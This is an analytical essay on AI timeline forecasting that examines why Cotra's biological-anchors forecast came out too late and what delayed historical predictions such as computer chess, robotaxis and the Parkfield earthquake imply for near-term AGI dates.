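Meeting a trigger removes some uncertainty. If the wait for the trigger and the lead time after it are independent, the variance of the final date is the sum of their variances, and only the lead time's variance remains once the trigger is met. In practice, the two are probably related. Lifland's argument that superintelligence would follow quickly if coding automation came soon applies here, so a forecaster who sees a trigger arrive early should also shorten their estimate of the lead time.

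Lead time also limits the agreement that Open Philanthropy hoped for. People with different timelines can accept the same commitment in principle, but they will disagree about where to set the trigger, which is again a dispute about timing. Someone who expects L to be six months needs a trigger that goes off early, even if it often goes off unnecessarily, while someone who expects ten years will regard the same trigger as a false alarm.

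## How Bio Anchors got the mechanism right and the date wrong

All four practices need some estimate of how fast a mechanism works. The best-documented example of a badly wrong estimate is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors (Bio Anchors). Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the scaling argument to forecast transformative AI around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI has improved with effective compute much as Cotra assumed, but that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

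Using the brain as a yardstick predates Bio Anchors. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 how many operations a brain performs per second and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Cotra instead asked how much computation it would take to train such a mind.

### From brains to a date

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. For a transformative model built like today's neural networks, she used

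training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to do what a person does in one second. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. N is the number of these periods the model needs to learn from, and it grows with the size of the model.

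The horizon, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. It is different from METR's time horizon. A model learning to write grammatical English may get useful feedback after every word, but abilities that evolution shaped over whole lifetimes might need feedback over years. A year has about 30 million seconds, so going from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon multiplies the compute requirement by about 30 million, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. Her median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon.

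She added three other anchors and gave each a weight. The weights below come from *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a comparison by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn.

| Anchor | Guide to the compute needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation a human brain performs over a lifetime | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network with quick feedback | 20% |
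| Neural network, medium horizon | Same network with slower feedback | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Same network with feedback over very long periods | 15% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

As Epoch AI explains, Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

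To turn the requirement into a date, she projected how much companies would spend on training, how cheap computation would become, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her best guess was a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by about 2032, 50% by about 2052 and 75% by about 2085. Hobbhahn points out that these are dates by which someone could afford the training run. He guessed that building the model and seeing its economic effects would take up to four more years.

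When Cotra released the draft, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many inputs "aren't pinned down well" and asked readers not to share key graphs on social media. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

### Davidson's feedback loops

Cotra's model left out the automation-feedback argument, which Tom Davidson added in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. As companies scale up from the lower level to the higher one, AI does part of the research and attracts more investment, so compute and algorithms improve faster. Davidson concluded in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that counting AI's research work shortens timelines. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to go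 from doing 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

This moved the median from 2053 to 2043, by Alexander's figures. But Alexander judged in February 2026 that AI had barely begun to improve itself, so the feedback loop can't explain why Cotra's date came to look so late. Most of the surprise had come earlier, from ordinary growth in the inputs.

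### The error in the growth rate

Alexander's figures come from John Crox, who compared the two models in 2025 with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year. It had grown 10.7 times a year, because companies had 3.6 times as much computation each year and used it 3.0 times as efficiently. (The two figures of 3.6 measure different things.)

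If growth is constant,

years needed = orders of magnitude to cross / log₁₀(yearly growth)

Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI at 12 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, would close it in 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, which is around 2042 counting from 2020. Growth of 10.7 times a year, or 1.029 orders of magnitude, would close it in 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years, around 2032.

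The formula assumes constant growth, which is a simplification. A median of 2053 implies average growth of only about 2.3 times a year, which makes sense if spending rises quickly at first and then approaches what the economy can afford. Davidson's feedback instead speeds growth up near the end. So the formula shows how sensitive the date is to growth, but it can't reproduce either model.

Cotra and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, so they largely anticipated the boom in data centres. They did not account for training runs getting longer, a trend Epoch AI later measured using 38 models released after 2020. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%.

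Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

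That argument was sensible, but its conclusion was backwards. Alexander cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress differed tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found the simple improvements for it, while many remained to be found for frontier language models.

The next table shows how much each part of the error matters when the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. The figure of 2.8 for growth in computation comes from Alexander's numbers (3.6 / 1.3).

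| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in computation per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, as assumed | 2.8 times | 21.6 |
| 1.7 times, Hernandez and Brown's rate | 2.8 times | 18.0 |
| 3.0 times, Epoch's rate | 2.8 times | 13.0 |
| 3.0 times, Epoch's rate | 3.6 times | 11.7 |

Cotra's downward adjustment moved her forecast about three and a half years later, and relying on image recognition moved it another five. She had little other evidence to use, since she knew of only one other systematic study, but she had also written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

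### The compute requirement changed too

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Crox started from the interactive version of the model, which gave about 2040, and made two changes. The new growth rates account for only about half of the shift.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in computation and algorithms | late 2034 |
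| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

His headline date of 2030 averages three scenarios, which put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

Crox based the lower requirement on existing AI. He judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more compute. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², measured with 2022 algorithms. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, and a different figure would change the date.

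This weakens Alexander's lesson that one bad parameter ruined an otherwise excellent forecast. The compute requirement was the part Cotra took from biology, and Crox reached 2030 only by replacing it with a judgement about present-day AI. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes a similar point about Kokotajlo, who admired the model but used his own estimate of the compute needed. It calls estimating the compute the hard part of the problem and says Cotra got it seriously wrong.

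That verdict seems too harsh, because Crox's figure is towards the low end of the range Cotra gave for neural networks. But her range was too wide to help much in choosing a date. The choice of horizon affects the date substantially, although Alexander thinks it hardly matters on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. With growth of 3.6 times a year, it takes 12.6 years to cross the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest neural-network medians, which is a bigger difference than the whole error in the growth rate makes. Even with growth of 10.7 times a year, it takes 6.8 years.

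The requirement may contain another mistake. Cotra estimated that technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, based partly on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander passes on in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

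If so, it is unclear which year's algorithms the requirement assumes, although the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3.0 a year, 20 years of progress amounts to 9.5 orders of magnitude. Assuming a faster rate makes this ambiguity worse.

### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* includes an imaginary conversation with Moravec, who defends his forecast by pointing to the careful graphs of computing power in his book. Yudkowsky objected that a regular trend in computing power doesn't show how much of it AGI needs. He also doubted that a term for algorithmic progress could cover future discoveries. He argued that if AGI came in 2040, its makers would build it by a method that nobody yet knew how to use.

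Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 because either deep learning would get there sooner than Cotra thought, or people would find something better in the meantime. Alexander credits this reasoning but notes that no new paradigm has appeared. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from the approach Cotra modelled, so Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late but had not identified why.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* defends Alexander on the method. Someone who multiplies five rough guesses, each off by about a factor of two, can expect to be off by a factor of about five, because some of the errors cancel. This reasoning fails if one guess has no connection to reality. The evolution anchor looks like such a guess, since more than 90% of the computation it counts took place in nematode worms. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the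 most plausible one barely changes the result. This shows that the evolution anchor had little effect on the result, but not that the remaining anchor is sound.

The same essay argues that Alexander understates how much recent models gain by computing for longer when they answer, which Cotra's model didn't measure. The essay estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that computing for longer at answer time soon costs more than hiring people, so it offers only a limited boost. If the essay is right, the scaling argument held in a looser form than Cotra's, in which capability rises predictably but training compute explains less of the rise.

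The blogger nostalgebraist made the criticism that has held up best. He argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. He focused on Moore's law. When he assumed that computers would never improve again, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 fell from 78% to 34%. But hardware trends over a century matter much less for a forecast of the next 10 or 20 years. Algorithmic progress turned out to matter more. He mentioned it only briefly, quoting Cotra's admission that she had done little research on it.

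Other people's inputs could also push the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran Cotra's model with estimates from superforecasters in a forecasting tournament. With those estimates, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while Cotra's own inputs put the median nearly 20 years before that. Asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%, so they evidently didn't believe the model even with their own inputs.

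In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits. The method has worked better for setting limits than for predicting the year, though its early limit is in doubt. If AGI arrives in 2029, it will fall outside Cotra's 80% interval.

### Whether wider inputs would have helped

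Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He wanted distributions that change over time. Alexander thinks such distributions might have shown that algorithmic progress was a crucial input and given more probability to very early AGI.

According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the distribution for the compute requirement already spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Adding uncertainty about growth changes such a wide distribution less than one might expect.

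To show this with a simple calculation, suppose the gap in 2020 was normally distributed, with a median of 12 orders of magnitude and an 80% range from about 7 to 17. In the second row of the table, the logarithm of yearly growth is also normally distributed, independently of the gap. Growth stays constant over time in every row.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of crossing by 2030 | Chance of crossing by 2032 |
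|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3.6 times | 5% | 9% |
| Median 3.6 times, 80% range from 1.5 to 8.7 | 10% | 16% |
| Exactly 10.7 times | 33% | 54% |

The first row is close to Cotra's own estimate of a 10% chance by 2032. Making the growth rate very uncertain roughly doubles the chance of arrival by 2030, which would have been a useful warning, but correcting the central estimate raises that chance more than sixfold. A wide range around a bad estimate would have included the dates that many forecasters now think likely, but given them a low probability.

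The range would also have needed to be wider than critics proposed at the time. Hobbhahn's best guess was that algorithmic efficiency would double every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or improve by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. His aggressive estimate was at most 2.0, well below Epoch's 3.0. He still got a median of 2036 from his best guess and 2032 from the aggressive version, largely because he also lowered the compute requirement. In December 2023 he moved his median for AGI to 2030 or earlier.

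A sensitivity test might have helped more than a wider distribution. If we assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and leave everything else unchanged, the simple calculation above gives a date more than eight years earlier. That result would have given readers in 2020 a reason to spend more time on algorithmic progress, the input Cotra had studied least. Cotra provided tools for changing the inputs, but readers had to know which one to change.

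### The corrected date is also untested

AGI has not arrived, so we don't yet know whether 2030 is right. Alexander notes that the corrected model matches current opinion. This match is weak support, because current forecasters have seen the same compute growth and AI models that Crox used.

Even the corrected growth rate is disputed. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks three times a year is too low for catch-up progress, meaning the reduction in computation needed to match what the best AI could already do. He suggests 10 to 30 times a year. If the rate were 30 times a year across the whole gap, and computation also grew 3.6 times a year, AI would have crossed 12 orders of magnitude in about six years, by 2026. Either catch-up progress is faster than progress at the frontier or the gap is larger than 12 orders of magnitude.

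The date also depends on the milestone. The corrected 2030 date is for AI that could do all the work in the economy, whether or not companies use it. Someone who takes Cotra's definition of transformative AI to mean economic growth of 20 to 30% a year can still defend a date in the 2040s.

Forecasters can score the parts separately as the evidence comes in, much as climate scientists separated forcing from warming. They can already check the growth rates up to 2025 against Epoch's data, but the compute requirement will take longer to test. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year, it will reach 10³⁵ FLOP, in terms of 2020 algorithms, around the end of 2031. If no AI can do most human work by then, faster algorithms will no longer explain the error, which will lie in the estimated requirement or in the scaling argument itself.

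## What past forecasts that came true late imply for near-term dates

The Bio Anchors forecast now looks too late, but the best-known failures in AI forecasting are dates that passed without the predicted event. Critics of near-term forecasts often cite these failures and expect today's dates to slip too. How strong that argument is depends on why the old dates slipped and which old forecasts people remember. A convenient way to compare cases is the delay ratio, the time an outcome took divided by the time forecast for it.

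### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech, written with Allen Newell and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

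Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's reasons at length. With J. C. Shaw, they had built a program that proved theorems using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking promising steps without checking every possibility. Other programs could play a fair game of checkers or learn to tell two letters apart. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". He cited the speed of research but gave no measurement of it.

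The chess forecast came true after 39 and a half years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, so its delay ratio is almost exactly 4. *Chess and Informatics* reports that programs first beat club players in the 1960s, reached a master's rating in 1981 and beat grandmasters in 1988. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet Newell and the AI researcher John McCarthy $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet, although he lost one game of the deciding match.

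Simon and Newell made their ten-year forecast before any program could beat a club player. If someone had made the same forecast in 1988, when programs were already beating grandmasters, it would have come true a year early.

In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Those reasons were about heuristics, but Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes allowed for an average move. Gobet's obituary *Herbert A. Simon* (2001) reports that Simon was pleased that the prediction had come true but disappointed that it had done so mainly through brute force.

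Simon also defended the mechanism in public. He and Toshinori Munakata noted in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that Deep Blue had only doubled its speed since losing to Kasparov in 1996. It considered four or five replies to each move on average, so doubling its speed let it look ahead less than half a move further (log 2 / log 4.5 ≈ 0.46, counting each player's move separately). They concluded that better chess knowledge explained most of the improvement. This explains that year's change well, but not why a computer needed to search 18 billion positions to beat a person who, by Simon and Munakata's estimate, looks at no more than about a thousand.

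The delay ratio of 4 that people quote comes from the only one of the four predictions that came true at a clear point. The other three rarely come up. The theorem prediction has certainly come true, since AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, but nobody can say exactly when it first did, because "important" has no agreed test. The psychology prediction still looks wrong after 69 years. Gobet writes that late in life Simon was disappointed to see neural-network models, and then neuroscience, displace the kind of psychology he had hoped for.

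### Robotaxis

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after his prediction. By September 2026 the service had reached 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the date of access for anyone with the app in San Diego, 14 years after the prediction. The delay ratio, the actual wait divided by the predicted five years, is 1.6 for Phoenix and 2.8 for San Diego.

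Brin was right that cars would drive without anyone at the wheel. But it took longer than he expected to get from a car that can usually drive itself to one that never needs a person to take over, and the service then spread one city at a time. Even now it is a small part of transport. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 Waymo rides a week in California in September, or roughly one for every 110 residents. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

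Other companies' promises were never fulfilled, so they have no delay ratio. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have driverless cars in ride services by 2021. In 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the technology for it. A list that includes Brin's forecast, which came true late, but leaves out Ford's makes the forecasters of the 2010s look more accurate than they were.

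### The Parkfield earthquake

Forecasters outside AI have missed dates even with good measurements and a physical model. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) forecast the next one for January 1988, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.2 years.

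In their model, the two sides of the fault move past each other at a steady 2.8 centimetres a year, except at the Parkfield section, which friction holds in place. Strain builds up there until it reaches a fixed threshold, and then the section slips by about 60 centimetres. That much movement takes about 21 years to build up again. An outside shock could set off an earthquake early, which was how they explained the one in 1934, but none could come late.

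The earthquake came on 28 September 2004. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, say the forecast got the section of fault and the size right. The timing model failed, because the fault had built up enough strain for another earthquake long before 2004. A nearby earthquake in 1983 may have relieved some of the stress, but that would explain a delay of a few years at most. Instruments installed to catch warning signs found none.

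The seismologists Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the forecast failed rather than came true late. They say an earthquake fitting the general description was reasonably likely by chance, and the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the one predicted. CISN, California's seismic network, notes that it ruptured in the opposite direction from the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966, and had no foreshock like the ones that came 17 minutes before those of 1934 and 1966.

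The interval was also too narrow for the data. Bakun and Lindh left out the anomalous 1934 earthquake when they fitted their line. The five gaps between earthquakes were about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Ignoring the physics and treating all five as draws from one normal distribution would also have put the next earthquake at 1988, but with a 95% interval of about 22 years either side. That interval runs to 2010 and includes the actual date. The forecast was much narrower because it relied on the mistaken theory that no earthquake could be late.

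Parkfield also shows how much a delay ratio depends on when the clock starts.

| Forecast | Time forecast | Time taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion, from 1957 | 10 years | 39.5 years | 4.0 |
| Self-driving cars for ordinary people, from 2012 to Phoenix | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Same, from 2012 to San Diego | 5 years | 14 years | 2.8 |
| Parkfield, from the 1985 forecast | 2.4 years | 19.1 years | 8.0 |
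| Parkfield, from the 1966 earthquake | 21.5 years | 38.3 years | 1.8 |

The delay ratio for an AI forecast also depends on the starting date. If someone in 2026 forecasts a milestone for 2028 and it arrives in 2030, the ratio is 2 when counted from the forecast, but 1.25 when counted from the release of GPT-3 in 2020.

### The record of dates for human-level AI

Three cases are too few to show how well AI forecasters do in general. The usual source on their record is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

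Experts' predictions were often 50 years apart. The paper also tested two popular jokes about the field. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The evidence didn't support this, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that AI is always about 20 years away, had more support. About a third of the predictions labelled as expert (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern.

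Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and repeated this in a 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh, but the finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noted that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for predictions that rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument, and 62 predictions carried that label. Experts who gave a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts, and Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

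Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by type of forecaster. "AGI researchers" here means people working specifically on general AI.

| Forecaster | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. Still, the groups no longer look alike, and people who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest. The table can't show whether this is because they know more about it or because they were already optimistic when they chose the work.

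The 15 failures still stand after the correction, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Only predictions dated before 2012 could have failed by then, so the failures exclude everyone who gave a later date. They are also hardly independent, because the absence of human-level AI in 2012 made all 15 wrong. Since no prediction in the database had come true, it can only give lower limits on the delay ratio for human-level AI.

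Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, asked whether past hype should change present views. He read several histories of the field and traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate even that hype. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in a narrow field.

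In one period, AI researchers wrongly predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon, and many learned from the mistake. The search behind the database found only three dates for human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992, which undermines the story that researchers have made this mistake every decade.

The mathematician I. J. Good stated an early forecast unusually well, but his range of dates was too narrow. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build a useful artificial brain within a century, and he guessed that, if so, it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". He expected it to design a better machine, setting off an "explosion". He had separated his confidence that it would happen from his uncertainty about when, but his range ended in 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years.

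### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent forecasters have often expected AI progress to come later than it did. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared them with the forecasts. In July 2025, AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The table shows the probabilities that superforecasters and specialists had given to this result and to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks.

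| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with an 8.6% probability sometimes happens, so no single row is strong evidence. But all four errors were in the same direction, as were the later ones on AI mathematics. Even people known for taking fast progress seriously gave low probabilities. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and the writer who offered him the bet gave 4% to a version that required solving the contest's hardest problem.

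The tournament's forecasters expected progress too late in AI and too early in climate technology. They expected machines to be removing at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Because the same people made both sets of forecasts in the same months, a general tendency towards optimism or caution can't explain both errors.

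One possible explanation is that test scores can improve as soon as a company trains a better model, while carbon capture plants have to be paid for and built, and robotaxis had to be built and approved. If so, dates for an Automated Coder, which is software that a company can use as soon as it works, should slip less than dates for transformative AI, which requires the rest of the economy to change. But Simon and Newell's predictions about chess and theorem-proving came true decades late even though neither needs factories, which is a reason not to rely on this explanation too much.

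The tournament results are little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust. Forecasters who did well on the short-term questions had similar views on long-term risks to those who did badly. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many questions were about things that change slowly, which favors such a rule.

### Which forecasts people count

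A list of forecasts that came true late omits those that came true early, which makes forecasters look too optimistic. It also omits those that never came true, or haven't yet, which makes the typical delay look too short. A ten-year forecast from 1957 can't yet have a delay ratio above 6.9, however long the event eventually takes, and a five-year forecast from 2016 can't have one much above 2. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody has a complete list from which to work out which is larger.

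People who publish dates are also not typical of their field. Muehlhauser thinks early researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it. The earliest survey he found supports this. In 1972, only 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists said computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% said it would take more than 50. If those in the first group were four times as likely as the others to publish a date, they would account for about 60% of published dates (4 × 0.27 / (4 × 0.27 + 0.73)), and a historian reading only publications would think most of the field had been badly wrong.

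AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guessed that dates people volunteer in public are less than a decade earlier than dates they give in surveys, and that groups selected for optimism give median dates about two decades earlier than others. These guesses concern forecasts that mostly looked decades ahead, so adding 20 years to a date two years away would assume that the bias is just as large for near-term forecasts.

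The forecasts that get the most attention in 2026 are still among the boldest, so readers who have heard of only one should look for panels and surveys before adopting it. This selection effect is a reason to give more weight to forecasters who were asked for a date than to those who volunteered one. Cautious forecasters don't have this bias to correct, so it gives them no reason to move their own dates later.

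Defenders of near-term dates also reply that early forecasters had almost nothing to measure. Simon and Newell had only a few programs to go on. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match a person's intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 phone is 2.9 million times faster than that computer. Today's forecasters can track computing power, time horizons and uplift from month to month.

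Extrapolating from measured trends helps, but less than its defenders suggest. All three dates published from 1971 to 1992 extrapolated measured trends in computing power, and at least one, Moravec's 2010, was wrong. Bakun and Lindh knew to within a fraction of a centimetre a year how fast strain was building up, but not how much strain the fault could take. AI forecasters are in a similar position when they can measure the growth of effective compute much better than they can estimate how much of it a milestone requires. Measurements of AI's performance on research work help more, just as chess ratings in 1988 were a better guide than computer speeds in 1957.

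### Moving dates later or widening the spread

Near-term dates could be corrected for this record by multiplying the forecast wait by a typical delay ratio, but the result depends heavily on which forecasts are included. The geometric mean (the usual average for ratios) is 3.7 for chess (4.0), robotaxis (1.6) and Parkfield (8.0). A fair list should also include forecasts that were too slow, such as the 2054 date that AI researchers gave in December 2024 for a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. It took 21 months instead of about 29 years, a delay ratio of 0.06. Adding that case lowers the average to 1.3.

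The average is no basis for a correction, because one case can change it so much. The cases also don't settle whether to correct by a ratio or by a number of years. Chess took four times as long as forecast, which made it almost 30 years late. If a forecast date is two years away, multiplying by 4 puts it eight years away, while adding 30 years puts it 32 years away. If the date is 20 years away, multiplying gives 80 years and adding gives 50.

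The four ratios range from 0.06 to 8, which supports a wide spread of dates. Armstrong and Sotala also recommended much more uncertainty rather than a later date. Grace's correction doesn't affect that advice, which they based on how much the forecasters disagreed.

In Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder, the median was 15 months away and the 80% interval ran from about 5 to 44 months, a factor of about 3 on either side. The next table shows the effect of widening that interval while keeping the same median. It assumes that the logarithm of the wait is normally distributed, then rules out arrival before early December, since no Automated Coder has arrived.

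| 80% interval in August | Median now | 90th percentile now | Chance of a delay ratio of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 either side | December 2027 | mid 2030 | 6% |
| Factor of 5 either side | March 2028 | mid 2033 | 16% |
| Factor of 8 either side | June 2028 | late 2038 | 24% |

A delay ratio of 4 would mean arrival in August 2031, and Kokotajlo's original spread gives only about a 6% chance of a wait that long. Someone who gives weight to the historical record might reasonably raise that to 16 or 24%. The median then moves three to six months later, because the wider distribution can't extend into the past, and the late end moves three to eight years later. Multiplying every wait by 4 would instead have moved the August median from November 2027 to August 2031.

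Past forecasts that came true late are a good reason to widen a narrow forecast but only a weak reason to move its median. Someone like Lifland, whose interval for the same milestone already ran to 2070, has much less reason to widen it. Forecasters who have only an analogy or a few demonstrations to go on are closer to Simon and Newell's position in 1957, so they should widen their forecasts more, and could reasonably move their medians later too.

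### Evidence about the mechanism

A missed date counts against a mechanism only if the forecaster relied on that mechanism, and most early AI forecasters did not rely on scaling. They expected people to write programs that reasoned with symbols and rules. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that such methods would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser suspected the critique would be poor, but when he read it he found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He thinks he would probably have sided with the sceptics if he had studied the field seriously at the time.

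In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which groups of components perform each function together and no single component has an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network. Shannon gave no date for it, and two years later he wrote that he expected little spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two. He did better than the optimists because he asked whether the methods of the time could perform these tasks.

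Someone who accepts the scaling argument would have expected the forecasts of the 1960s to fail, because computers were millions of times too slow. In the earlier formula, F and G were both close to zero for any date before 1990, so these failures barely change the odds on scaling. They count against symbolic programming and against treating a few good demonstrations as proof that the rest will follow. Moravec's failed forecast is more relevant because he relied on computing power, but it mainly shows that he either underestimated how much was needed or expected people to use the available power sooner than they did.

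A forecast that comes true can mislead in the same way if we score it only by whether the event happened. Chess computers did beat the champion, but mostly by a method that Simon had not been counting on, so his correct prediction is weak evidence for his theory of heuristics.

Of the early forecasts, Good's is the one that relied on automation feedback. His 1978 date passed, but his argument needs a machine good enough to help design its successor, and none existed then. His misses showed that building such a machine was harder than he thought, but they provided almost no evidence about what would happen once it existed, because nobody could observe that until AI began doing AI research.

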